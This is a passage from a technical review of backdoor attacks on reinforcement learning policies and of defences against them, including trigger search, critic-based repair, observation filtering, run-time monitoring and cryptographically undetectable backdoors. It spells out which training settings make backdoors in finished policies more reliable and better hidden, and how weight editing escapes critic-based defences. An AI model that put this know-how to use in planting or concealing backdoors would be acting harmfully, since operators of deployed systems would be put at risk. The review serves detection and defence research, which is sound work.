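Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to competition for the network's capacity. In a finished policy, the backdoor must take over pathways (groups of connections that work together) that already serve the task, while continued training pushes the policy back toward its original behaviour.

Ma and colleagues support this explanation with measurements of weight size, gradient alignment and sharpness. Their illustrations show a few unusually large weights in a backdoored network, which suggests that the backdoor depends on a small number of connections. Weights are also larger overall in finished policies than in policies attacked from scratch, which they take as a sign that finished networks are less able to change. Weight size is the only one of the three measurements that they compare directly between the stages.

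Gradient alignment indicates whether learning one thing helps or harms another. If $g_i$ is the direction in which observation $i$ would change the weights, the alignment of two observations is

$$\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

An alignment near 1 means learning from either observation produces the same change, and an alignment near −1 means learning from one undoes what was learned from the other. In an example with 64 observations, the triggered observation had an alignment near zero with the rest. This is consistent with the backdoor using separate connections, but it is weak evidence of competition, because a direct conflict would produce negative values.

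Sharpness measures how steeply the training loss curves around the current weights. It is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Poisoning widened the range of sharpness during training by 635% and the range of weight size by 99%. Backdoors therefore make training less stable, which may help testers detect them. However, these figures compare poisoned training with ordinary training, so they don't show how early and late attacks differ.

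The classic tasks also fit the explanation poorly. Competition should make late attacks at least somewhat harder there too, but average success rose slightly. Perhaps a simple task leaves much of the network unused, so the backdoor has room to form. Running the same attack on narrower and wider networks, or on checkpoints saved at different points in training, would test the explanation more directly.

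### Shrinking randomness as another cause

For continuous actions, PPO usually learns an average action and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. This noise lets the policy try alternatives, and it often shrinks during training. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions the expected gradient size grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$, and sharpness in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, these bounds rise by factors of 5 and 25. The paper did not study backdoors, but its result suggests that any new behaviour would be harder to add smoothly once the policy has lost most of its randomness.

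A policy with little randomness also rarely tries the target action. Suppose the target for one joint is 1 unit from the policy's average action, and any action within 0.05 of the target counts as a match. With $\sigma = 1$, the policy would match it about 2.4% of the time. With $\sigma = 0.2$, it would do so about once in a million attempts, so it would almost never receive the reward for the target action.

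Shrinking randomness could help explain the results for Bipedal Walker and the robots. It cannot explain the decline on Lunar Lander, where the policy chooses from four discrete actions and has no $\sigma$. DDPG and MADDPG policies are deterministic, so this explanation does not apply to them in this form either. Shrinking randomness also matters less if the adversary can write the target action into the training record, as in the comparison by Ma and colleagues.

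### Methods that keep a network able to learn

Networks often become worse at learning new things as training continues, a problem known as plasticity loss. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparing a used network with a fresh one. In simplified form,

$$\text{plasticity loss} = c(\text{trained start}) - c(\text{random start})$$

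where $c$ is the error that remains on a new task after further training. A positive value means that the network would have learned the new task better from random weights.

Developers use training methods called plasticity interventions to prevent this loss and help policies keep learning, not to stop attacks. Klein and colleagues catalogue more than 50 of these methods. Ma and colleagues tested seven and found that most had little effect on attack success when policies were trained from scratch. The results for finished policies are below.

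| Intervention | What it does | Success, physics | Success, robotic | Clean performance, robotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.4% | 17.8% | 74.5% |
| Shrink & Perturb | Shrinks all weights slightly and adds small random values | 19.5% | 10.8% | 51.6% |
| Weight clipping | Keeps every weight within a fixed range | 27.6% | 9.6% | 54.4% |
| Spectral normalisation | Limits how much a layer can amplify its input | 24.3% | 15.7% | 56.5% |
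| Weight decay | Penalises large weights | 25.1% | 16.3% | 61.1% |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales the activity within each layer | 17.8% | 12.5% | 56.8% |
| ReDo | Resets the least active neurons | 21.3% | 15.2% | 60.5% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | Favours weights around which the loss is flat | 29.5% | 32.6% | 81.4% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that SAM makes backdoors more dangerous and that the other six mitigate them, but weight clipping is a doubtful case. It lowered late success by about 17% in relative terms across all nine environments, but raised it from 23.4% to 27.6% on the physics tasks. When they repeated TrojDRL on those tasks with five clipping settings, every setting gave a higher success rate than no clipping. They still call this mitigation because clean performance dropped from 100% to between 83% and 91%. A damaged policy may be easier to reject in testing,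 but clipping did not make the backdoor less likely to work on these tasks.

They also conclude that interventions matter more at the later stage. They argue that training from scratch keeps reshaping the policy's pathways, which dilutes any disturbance, whereas a finished policy has established pathways that are harder to rebuild. Clean performance on the robots supports this. Six of the interventions lowered it by 13 to 23 points in finished policies, while none changed it by more than 5 points in policies trained from scratch. The interventions had almost no effect on ordinary training without poisoning. It would also help to know how each one affects a finished policy that continues training on clean experience, since weight clipping, for example, could damage such a policy without an attack.

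Whether the claim holds for attack success depends on how the change is measured. On the robots, five of the six interventions supposed to mitigate the attacks lowered success by more percentage points when the attack took place during training from scratch than when it targeted a finished policy. Layer normalisation cut success from 59.5% to 45.5% during training from scratch and from 17.8% to 12.5% in finished policies. In Predator-Prey with DDPG, layer normalisation cut success from 66.5% to 21.2% during training from scratch but barely changed it in finished policies, where it went from 40.5% to 41.7%.

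### Whether plasticity loss is the cause

Ma and colleagues suggested in 2025 that late attacks are less effective because trained policies have lost plasticity, and that restoring it might therefore help an adversary. In their later results on the robots, only one of the seven interventions supports this prediction. The other six may also break up the backdoor as it forms, which could cancel any benefit. The experiment does not show that plasticity loss causes the difference between the stages.

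The wider research only partly supports the idea. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents on a series of changing tasks. In two of the three types of change, agents that kept their weights did clearly worse than agents that started afresh each time. Larger weights predicted worse learning, which fits the measurements from finished policies, but Juliani and Ash caution that this does not establish a cause. Some interventions that had worked with other algorithms failed with PPO, so a policy trained with an intervention has not necessarily kept its plasticity.

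In another study of simulated robots, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bordne and Biedenkapp found that plasticity-preserving methods improved learning on two harder tasks but not on the easiest. This resembles the split between simple and complex tasks in the backdoor results, although they used a different algorithm and no attacks. They also found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training. If that is also true of PPO, an adversary who gains access partway through full training might already face much of the difficulty of attacking a finished policy.

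### How sharpness-aware minimisation helps a backdoor

An ordinary training step follows the gradient $g$ at the current weights. SAM first moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original weights. The resulting update is approximately

$$\tilde g \approx g + \frac{\rho}{\|g\|}\,Hg$$

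where $H$ is the Hessian. This gives extra weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply. Ma and colleagues assume that all triggered examples push the weights in one such direction, with curvature $\lambda_b$. They then prove that SAM multiplies the influence of a triggered example in that direction by

$$1 + \frac{\rho\,\lambda_b\,\|r\|^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

where $r$ is the part of the gradient that comes from ordinary experience. With $\rho = 0.01$, $\|g\| = 1$ and $\|r\|^2 = 0.9$, a curvature of 100 would nearly double the triggered example's influence, while a curvature of 1 would raise it by less than 1%.

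The proof does not fully explain the results. SAM also amplifies steep directions that belong to the ordinary task, so the backdoor gains an advantage only if its direction is steeper. The formula does not depend on whether the policy is already trained, so it does not explain why SAM raised attack success on the robots from 17.8% to 32.6% in finished policies but only from 59.5% to 60.2% in policies trained from scratch. On the classic tasks, SAM lowered attack success in finished policies from 73.6% to 68.4%.

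Nearly three-quarters of the late gain on the robotic tasks came from TrojDRL, whose success rate rose from 34.4% to 77.8%. UNIDOOR's rose from 26.4% to 38.4%, while SleeperNets' fell slightly. Combining SAM with other interventions raised the average further, up to 41.8% with weight clipping and spectral normalisation. Ma and colleagues suggest that weight clipping frees connections for the backdoor, spectral normalisation spreads it across more of them, and SAM stabilises the result. This explanation fits the robotic tasks but not the physics tasks, where the combination gave 23.7%, about the same as no intervention.

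With this combination, late TrojDRL attacks on the robots succeeded 91.6% of the time, and the policies kept 91.4% of their clean performance. TrojDRL with ordinary training from scratch succeeded 97.4% of the time, but the policies kept only 72.0% of their clean performance. The late attack was therefore almost as reliable and much better hidden. How hard it is to poison a finished robot policy depends heavily on the training method, which an adversary who fine-tunes a private copy can choose.

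Ma and colleagues note that an adversary could remove weight clipping or ReDo from a downloaded policy's training setup with little effect, but removing spectral or layer normalisation would usually damage the policy, because the network has learned to depend on that normalisation. An adversary who can only poison the owner's fine-tuning has to work with whatever methods the owner uses.

### How far the comparison applies

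The networks in the main comparison had three or four layers of 64 units, or roughly ten thousand weights at most. Policies that process camera images are usually much larger and may have more unused capacity. That would make it easier to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning if competition for capacity is the main obstacle, but the study does not test this.

Ma and colleagues also let every attack change the recorded actions, including attacks that did not originally require it. In the 2025 experiments with training from scratch, removing this ability from UNIDOOR cut its success rate from 88.8% to 42.1% on the robotic tasks, but only from 85.5% to 84.3% on the classic and physics tasks. We can therefore infer little from the baseline rates about an adversary who can alter only observations and rewards.

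Other changes may have weakened particular attacks. SleeperNets ran with a weighting factor of 0.5, which appears to mean that the adversary subtracted only half of the future value, and this had already weakened the attack in Car Racing. BadRL ran without its tuned triggers. In a separate test on finished policies, tuning the triggers raised BadRL's success on the physics tasks from 27.7% to 32.6% but lowered it on the classic tasks from 69.8% to 66.7%. That test did not include the robots, where BadRL had done worst.

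The 0.4% cap also matters, because the fine-tuning attack by Huang and colleagues, which usually worked on a physical robot, poisoned 5% of the experience. All the attacks in the comparison poisoned further training, so their low success rates at the late stage do not apply to weight editing, with which Vyas and colleagues achieved near-perfect success on finished Atari policies.

Average success rates matter less to an adversary who can keep trying on a private copy. Results varied widely between runs and tasks, and TrojDRL's late success rate on the robots was 34.4%, plus or minus 31.1 points. If a third of attempts succeed completely and the rest fail, as the Bipedal Walker results suggest, five independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of producing at least one working backdoor.

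## Testing a policy for a backdoor before deployment

An adversary who can keep trying on a private copy of the policy will release only a version whose backdoor works, so an assessor should assume that any backdoor in the released file is reliable. Tests differ mainly in what they require. Some need only the policy and a simulator, while others need the weights, the critic, a clean original or access to the training run. It makes sense to begin with the tests that require the least.

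### Clean test episodes

The simplest test is to run the policy in an unmodified environment and watch for bad behaviour. This exposes a backdoor only if the trigger turns up by chance. If the trigger appears in a share $p$ of states, the probability that $n$ independent states all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a trigger appears in one state in a million, a test of 100,000 states has about a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million states, which is practical in a fast simulator. For comparison, Vyas and colleagues (2024) trained each of their grid-world agents on 60 million frames.

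However, consecutive states are not independent. If the trigger still occupies one state in a million but stays in view for 50 steps whenever it appears, it appears on average once every 50 million steps. A test of 100,000 steps would then miss it about 99.8% of the time. Varying the starting conditions therefore helps more than running longer episodes.

Testing a policy in normal operation will not reveal a trigger that never occurs there, however many episodes it runs. One such trigger is a white square in the corner of an Atari screen. Vyas and colleagues designed another for Breakout, a missing tile in the wall, which looks like part of the game but is practically ruled out by its mechanics.

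Some triggers are so common that ordinary testing should catch them. Ashcraft and Karra fine-tuned one member of a team of four that had to surround a fleeing agent. The backdoor was triggered when the team was one step away from surrounding its target, and the backdoored agent then held back. Any competent team reaches that position, so a tester who counted completed captures would notice the problem.

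A tester who controls the environment can create rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. In Ashcraft and Karra's lava world, the tester can choose the positions of the river, the gap and the extra squares at the start of each episode, and so could test every possible layout. This is practical on a small grid but not for camera images.

If a policy shows no bad behaviour in $n$ independently sampled ordinary states, a tester can be 95% confident that it behaves badly in fewer than about $3/n$ of such states, or three in 100,000 when $n$ is 100,000. This bound is useful for estimating how often the policy will fail by accident, but it doesn't limit how often an adversary can cause failures by presenting the trigger deliberately, whether the tampering took place during fine-tuning or full training.

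### Comparison with a trusted original

If the assessor has a copy of the policy from before the tampering, comparing it with the received policy takes little effort and is hard for an adversary to evade. The first step is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from every byte of a file. If the original and received files have the same hash, nobody changed the file in between. The reference hash should come from a source that the adversary could not edit, which may rule out the page that hosts the download.

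If the hashes differ, the assessor can compare the weights. The weight-editing attack InfrectroRL rewrites only a few neurons, and these would stand out in the comparison. In the network that Vyas and colleagues (2025) use to explain the attack, the first of these neurons has a weight of exactly zero for every input outside the trigger's position. Ordinary training rarely produces this pattern, so an assessor might be able to look for it even without an original copy to compare against, though Vyas and colleagues did not test this.

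In the third comparison, the assessor gives both policies the same recorded observations and compares their action probabilities. This is much more sensitive than comparing scores, because both policies face identical situations and chance does not affect the result. It is most useful when the two files have different formats, so their hashes cannot match. A difference shows that something changed, but the comparison does not reveal the backdoor itself unless the recordings contain the trigger.

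These comparisons can detect fine-tuning and weight-editing attacks, but not a backdoor inserted during the original training, because the publisher's hash then matches the backdoored file. The assessor can still compare the training software with trusted releases. Vyas and colleagues call for such integrity checks and for records of where each model came from, but did not build or test either.

### Searching for a trigger through play

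Without an original policy, the assessor can search for the trigger. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for two-player games in which the trigger is a sequence of the opponent's moves, as in BackdooRL.

The defender freezes the suspect policy and trains an opponent to make it lose. The opponent moves for 10 steps against humanoid robots or 40 against four-legged ones, then stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect's rewards. The wait is necessary because a backdoored robot can take dozens of steps to fail. A sound policy should cope with an opponent that does nothing, so if a humanoid falls over, or a four-legged robot's total reward is an extreme outlier, the defender treats the opponent's moves as a trigger.

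The search requires access to the game and its rewards, but not to the suspect policy's weights or critic. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies for each type of robot and game, and classified every policy correctly by searching from many random starting conditions.

A single search can easily miss a trigger. In the worst-performing variants tested, only 11.6% of starting conditions led to a trigger for four-legged robots and 36.6% for humanoids. If each attempt had an independent 11.6% chance of success, an assessor would need 25 attempts for a 95% chance of finding at least one trigger.

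*Plan2Cleanse* replaces the trained opponent with a tree search, the kind of look-ahead that chess and Go programs use. The search tries opponent moves in a simulator and gives a sequence of moves $a_1, \dots, a_T$ the score

$$Q(a_{1:T}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1} r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the suspect's reward. It then spends most of its effort extending the sequences that hurt the suspect most, and replays the best ones to confirm that they work reliably. The table shows how often each method found a valid trigger, over 500 random seeds with up to 1,000 episodes each. The mobile-network rows concern a simulated base-station controller whose backdoor responds to its trigger almost always, sometimes or rarely.

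| Suspect policy | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse against the four-legged robot, so they are worth trying before anything more elaborate, although they were nearly useless elsewhere. The tree search also needed less simulation than PolicyCleanse, averaging 46 environment steps per trigger for the humanoid compared with 765.

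Neither method found a trigger in the clean policies tested, though either could find a natural trojan. Both rely only on the policy's behaviour, so they do not depend on when the adversary planted the backdoor. They can detect a backdoor only if the failure it causes affects the reward or another outcome the defender measures, such as a fall.

### Using the critic to find a trigger

Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD* (2023), use a trace that altered rewards leave in the critic. An adversary who pays a bonus for the target action also teaches the critic that observations with the trigger are valuable. The defender can therefore look for a small pattern $\Delta$ that raises the predicted value. In simplified form, the search solves

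$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[Q_\pi(s+\Delta,\ \pi(s+\Delta))\big] - \lambda_1 \|\Delta\|_1 - \lambda_2 R(\Delta)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of two penalties, one on large patterns and one, $R$, on scattered ones. The defender then adds the pattern to every observation in a clean environment and measures the real reward:

$$\phi = \frac{\bar G_\Delta - \bar G}{G_{\max}}$$

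Here $\bar G_\Delta$ and $\bar G$ are the average scores with and without the pattern, and $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference between scores. A pattern that the critic rates highly should improve a clean policy's score or leave it unchanged, but in a backdoored policy the real score falls sharply while the predicted value rises. BIRD flags a policy if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower. This strict threshold limits false alarms but might miss a backdoor that forces only a mildly harmful action.

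Chen and colleagues tested nine attack settings, each with five backdoored and five clean policies. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are backdoored with the share of backdoored policies that are flagged. On Q*bert the score was 0.909, which corresponds to finding all five backdoors and wrongly flagging one clean policy. In the humanoid game You Shall Not Pass the score was 0.667, the same as a tester would get by flagging all ten policies. With so few policies per setting, one mistake changes the score considerably.

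BIRD repairs a flagged policy by first resetting the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered pattern. It then retrains the policy on the real rewards with that pattern present, while keeping its behaviour on clean observations close to the original. The recovered pattern rarely matches the real trigger exactly, but Chen and colleagues found that both activate many of the same neurons. In a cooperative combat game with the trigger present, the repaired team won 90.7% of games, compared with 6.7% for a team retrained without the reset.

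The table gives average Atari scores without the trigger, then with it, for policies attacked with TrojDRL. The last column gives results for an earlier defence, which filters observations.

| Game | No defence | BIRD | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 / 8 | 320 / 269 | 142 / 140 |
| Space Invaders | 610 / 19 | 529 / 543 | 238 / 325 |
| Q*bert | 13,488 / 150 | 13,389 / 12,694 | 4,941 / 6,180 |
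| Seaquest | 1,719 / 146 | 1,741 / 1,686 | 932 / 853 |

SHINE (Yuan et al., 2024) starts with recorded episodes. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it finds the states where a trigger was probably active, identifies the features that drove the policy's decisions in those states, and retrains the policy to ignore those features. It therefore suits environments where the trigger already appears, since a clean environment may have no triggered states to find.

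Evidence on SHINE is mixed. *Plan2Cleanse* reports a failed attempt to reproduce SHINE's published performance, even with the official code and advice from SHINE's first author. But Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, found that SHINE raised a backdoored Breakout policy's score with the trigger present from 33 to 571. The policy had scored 445 without the trigger.

Both repairs work less well when an attack keeps its rewards within the normal range. Yu and colleagues measured the share of lost performance that each defence recovered. For BIRD it fell from 88% against ordinary attacks to 64% against one that limits its changes to the rewards, as Q-Incept does. For SHINE it fell from 107% to 72%. (Values above 100% mean that the repaired policy beat the original's clean score.)

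### The same repairs after weight editing

Vyas and colleagues (2025) tested two repair methods, BIRD and SHINE, on policies attacked during training with TrojDRL and on finished policies altered with InfrectroRL. The table shows average scores after each repair, evidently with the trigger present. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Repair | Attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
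| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330 | 545 |
| SHINE | InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5 | 190 |
| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275 | 548 |
| BIRD | InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

Both methods restored the TrojDRL policies to near-normal play, but the InfrectroRL policies still lost almost every point in Pong. BIRD may have helped a little in Space Invaders, since individual scores after the repair ranged from 115 to 620, compared with an average of about 600 for a clean policy.

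Vyas and colleagues attribute the failure to the defences' focus on observations. A more specific explanation for BIRD's failure is that its search for triggers relies on the critic's value estimates. InfrectroRL changes the policy's weights after training and never alters a reward, so the critic is not trained to assign the trigger a high value, and its estimates cannot guide the search to the trigger.

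If that is right, how the adversary planted the backdoor matters more than when. An adversary who fine-tuned a finished policy with altered rewards would probably leave the same trace in the critic as one who altered the original training. TrojanTO would leave no such trace, because the policies it attacks have no critic. A supplier may also deliver a policy without its critic, or with a different one. Chen and colleagues discuss extending BIRD to these cases, but buyers should demand the critic from the original training run if they can.

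### Filtering observations

The filtering defence in the earlier table comes from Bharti and colleagues (2022) and comes with a proof. The defender records clean observations, works out the main directions in which they vary, and projects every new observation onto those directions before the policy receives it. Write $E$ for the space those directions span and $P$ for the projection onto it. If the trigger $\Delta$ lies entirely outside $E$, then $P\Delta = 0$ and

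$$P(s+\Delta) = Ps + P\Delta = Ps$$

so the policy never receives the trigger.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the idea to controllers for mobile networks and sets out the assumptions. The trigger must lie wholly outside $E$, and the average size of observations that contain it must be bounded. The policy must also match a good policy in normal operation, and its output must not change too abruptly as its input changes. In the paper's experiments, recovery stayed at 100% even when the defender had only eight clean states instead of the usual 2,048.

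The first assumption is the weak point. Vyas and colleagues (2024) confirmed that the filter removes a white square from the corner of the Breakout screen. It did not remove their own trigger, a missing tile, even with 32,768 clean samples, and changing the number of directions made no substantial difference. Normal Breakout screens contain many arrangements of tiles, so a missing tile lies largely inside $E$.

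The filter can also remove detail that the policy needs. It cut the clean Breakout score by about half in experiments by Chen and colleagues, but the loss in the *Plan2Cleanse* experiments was only 6%. Its reported running time ranges from about two hours to several days. An assessor would have to measure both the drop in score and the running time on the policy being tested. The method doesn't require the weights or knowledge of how the policy was trained, so it could work against tampering during either fine-tuning or full training, provided that the trigger is not a normal part of the environment.

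### Unusual activity inside the network

A trigger made from ordinary parts of the environment may still produce unusual activity in the network. Vyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with a clean agent and a backdoored agent in Ashcraft and Karra's lava world. Without the trigger, each agent succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes. Many neurons in the backdoored network had significantly different activity when the trigger was in view than when the goal was in view.

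To set up the detector, the defender runs the policy through 10,000 clean episodes and records the normal activation range of each monitored neuron, for example between its 2nd and 98th percentiles. During operation, the detector counts the neurons outside their ranges and raises an alarm if the count passes a threshold. The best version caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it.

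The detector's usefulness depends on how rare triggers are. Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger. Over 100,000 episodes, the detector would catch 92 of the 100 triggered ones and wrongly flag about 3,000 others, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. This may be tolerable if an alarm just makes a car hand control to its driver, but shutting down a production line that often would be expensive.

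The published accuracy may also be an overestimate, because the researchers tried nine sets of ranges and 80 thresholds and judged them on episodes that contained the trigger, which a real user would not have. The evidence comes from a single task and a backdoor learned through altered rewards. InfrectroRL uses only one neuron in each layer, so a detector that counts unusual neurons may respond to it differently.

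The detector needs the policy's weights and a clean environment. The defender can calibrate the detector before deployment, but it can raise a meaningful alarm only when the trigger appears.

### Learning from known backdoors

In the reinforcement learning rounds of IARPA's TrojAI programme, contestants had to build detectors that could tell whether a policy had a backdoor without waiting for its trigger to appear. Vyas and colleagues describe a set of 300 policies for training and testing that had learned a lava-crossing task with in-distribution triggers.

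Acharya and colleagues did well in two of the 2023 rounds, one in the lava world and one in a randomised version of it. They measured how sensitive each policy's advantage estimates were to every part of its observation. They then used policies labelled as clean or backdoored to train a second model, which turned those measurements into a probability that a new policy had a backdoor.

This approach could in principle detect tampering at any stage, as long as the labelled examples include similar attacks. But to produce those examples, someone assessing one warehouse robot would first have to train many clean and backdoored policies for the same task, which Vyas and colleagues consider impractical for an end user. The approach makes more sense for an organisation that repeatedly buys policies for one standard task. Success in a small grid world is also weak evidence that it would work on robots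 with cameras.

### Watching the training run

Owners who train their own policies can look for signs of tampering during training. Ma and colleagues propose tracking the sharpness of the training loss, which became unstable under poisoning, and investigating any sudden spike or drop.

They have not built such a detector, and they name two obstacles. Normal sharpness varies too much between tasks for a single threshold to work, and researchers do not know what else might cause abnormal values. A team could reduce the first problem by keeping sharpness records from several trusted runs of the same task. Training with SAM might also hide a backdoor from the detector, because SAM reduced the sharpness associated with backdoors to about 2% of its usual level.

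The method suits tampering with a run that the owner controls, whether full training or later fine-tuning. It doesn't help with a downloaded policy, because the adversary's training happened elsewhere, or with weight editing, which involves no training to monitor.

### Defences that work during operation

If testing cannot rule out a backdoor, the operator can prepare a defence for use after deployment. BehaviorGuard monitors the policy's action probabilities. At step $t$, it calculates

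$$\text{drift}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. If drift stays above a threshold for five steps in a row, the software begins to replace the policy's choice, half the time, with the action most typical of that moment in a clean episode.

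Yu and colleagues tested this defense on four Atari games and several multi-agent games. With the trigger present, it raised the average Seaquest score from 141 to 1,656, almost the same as the score without a trigger. In the humanoid game You Shall Not Pass, it raised the win rate from 18.3% to 47.8%. Unlike BIRD and SHINE, the defense was about as effective against the attack with limited reward changes as against ordinary ones. Running 1,000 episodes with it took 16 minutes instead of 14, after 19 minutes of calibration.

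Yu and colleagues also argue that backdoored policies drift slightly even without a trigger, which would make the measure useful before deployment. To detect this drift, however, the defender needs clean runs from a comparable clean policy. If the only baseline comes from the suspect policy, it already includes any permanent drift, so that drift will look normal.

The replacement actions depend on the time step, not on what the agent currently observes. That may work in games that unfold similarly each time, but a robot in a busy warehouse has no typical action for its 300th step. The defence also waits five steps, which lets the first harmful actions through. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it may need recalibrating if the opponent changes or the policy is updated, and they have not tested it against adversaries who prepare for it.

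*Plan2Cleanse* offers a second approach, using the triggers its search found. When an opponent's move falls close to a known trigger, the software simulates several alternatives from the current position and chooses the one with the best predicted result. Otherwise the policy runs unchanged. This raised the humanoid's win rate against an opponent using the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 47.0% for a clean policy. The four-legged robot's win rate reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% after repair by PolicyCleanse.

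The simulation takes time. Each replacement took about 26 milliseconds for the mobile network, which was fast enough for that task. The humanoid needed about 2,000 simulated steps per decision, which could be too slow for a physical robot. The defence also cannot respond to a trigger that the earlier search missed. *PolicyGuard* (2026) proposes another run-time defence, which checks individual steps.

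These defences depend on a policy's behaviour, so they could help against tampering at any stage. But the main tests of BehaviorGuard assume an adversary who controls training, so the results may not apply to weight editing.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests may not catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that an adversary can give any classifier, a model that assigns inputs to categories, a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by submitting inputs and observing outputs. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe.

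A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. Valid signatures are so rare among possible inputs that a tester without the secret key has practically no chance of finding one. If one input in $2^{128}$ contained a valid signature, a trillion random inputs would have about one chance in $3 \times 10^{26}$ of including one. Even a tester who obtained one triggered input could not use it to create others.

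The theorem is about classifiers, and no published proof appears to extend it to reinforcement learning policies. Its argument seems to apply to at least one kind of policy, though. A policy that has no memory and picks from a short list of actions is mathematically a classifier of observations. Running it in a simulator means giving it a series of observations that depend partly on its earlier actions, and the theorem already covers inputs chosen this way. If the simulator is efficient, a test based on episodes should therefore do no better than any other test.

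Physical systems make such a backdoor harder to use. The signature must fit in the observation, and while a camera image has enough room, a handful of sensor readings may not. It must also reach the policy almost unchanged, and a printed pattern seen through a moving camera would probably lose too much detail. An adversary who could write directly to the sensor data would avoid this problem.

An assessor with access to the weights has more evidence to examine. Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim that the signature construction would escape such an inspection. They leave open whether natural training methods could produce a backdoor that survives inspection of the weights and whose triggers outsiders cannot copy. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) assumes that the supplier obfuscates the network, rewriting it to compute the same outputs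 while hiding how it does so. The paper proves that the backdoor is then undetectable, whereas an inspector could read the key in the plain network. A buyer therefore has good reason to refuse an obfuscated policy.

The result matters most when the adversary trained the policy, because the buyer then has no clean original to compare it with. Passing every behavioural test cannot prove that the policy is clean, so the buyer must rely partly on trust in the supplier, or on limits outside the policy, such as a separate controller that caps a robot's speed whatever action the policy chooses.

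The published backdoors in policies are easier to find than backdoors could be in theory. The network learns to recognise a trigger from examples, and networks trained this way often respond to similar patterns too. BIRD can disable a backdoor using only an approximate copy of its trigger. In the four-legged robot, even random moves exposed the backdoor from more than half of the starting points.

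## Whether retraining or fine-tuning removes a backdoor

In published experiments on control and game policies, further training on clean experience usually weakened a backdoor but often left it usable. A team that cannot rule out a backdoor by testing may try such training to remove it. Many teams fine-tune a downloaded policy anyway, to adapt it to their own robot or task.

### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

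Fine-tuning corrects a policy's response to the observations the policy encounters. If the trigger never appears during fine-tuning, the policy never loses reward for taking the target action. Its response to the trigger can change only as a side effect of updates to weights that also handle ordinary observations.

Let $L_{\text{trig}}$ measure how far the policy's response to the trigger is from its ordinary behaviour. A small training step on clean experience changes this quantity by approximately

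$$\Delta L_{\text{trig}} \approx -\eta\,(g_{\text{trig}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $g_{\text{trig}}$ is the gradient of $L_{\text{trig}}$ and $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the gradient of the ordinary training loss. The step weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions. It does almost nothing if they are at right angles or if the clean gradient is small. Both conditions are plausible. In the 64-observation example from *Angel or Demon*, the triggered observation's gradient had almost no alignment with the others. A policy that already does its task well also has little left to learn, so its clean gradient averages close to zero.

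The weight-editing attack InfrectroRL is an extreme case because the neurons in its planted pathway are meant to output zero on clean observations. In a typical network, a neuron held at zero passes no gradient to its incoming weights, and its outgoing weights get none because their input is zero. Clean fine-tuning should therefore leave the pathway intact unless the training method also shrinks every weight. Changes elsewhere in the network could still weaken the pathway's influence on the final action. Vyas and colleagues did not test InfrectroRL against plain fine-tuning.

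Honest training has a better chance against an in-distribution trigger. If Ashcraft and Karra's lava agent kept training in grids where the cross or T sometimes appeared, it would walk into the lava, lose reward and probably learn to stop. The trigger would have to appear often enough for those losses to change the policy.

### Further training on simple tasks and a game

Ma and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes backdoors planted by their own attack, UNIDOOR, in two simple control tasks. Using the original training settings, they trained backdoored policies for another 1 million steps in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part chain above a set height, and another 5 million in Pendulum. A competent Acrobot policy finishes an episode in about 114 steps, so 1 million steps is equivalent to nearly 9,000 episodes.

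Attack success fell gradually in these tests but did not disappear, and clean performance barely changed. Ma and colleagues graph the results but do not state the final success rates, so it is hard to say how dangerous the remaining backdoors were.

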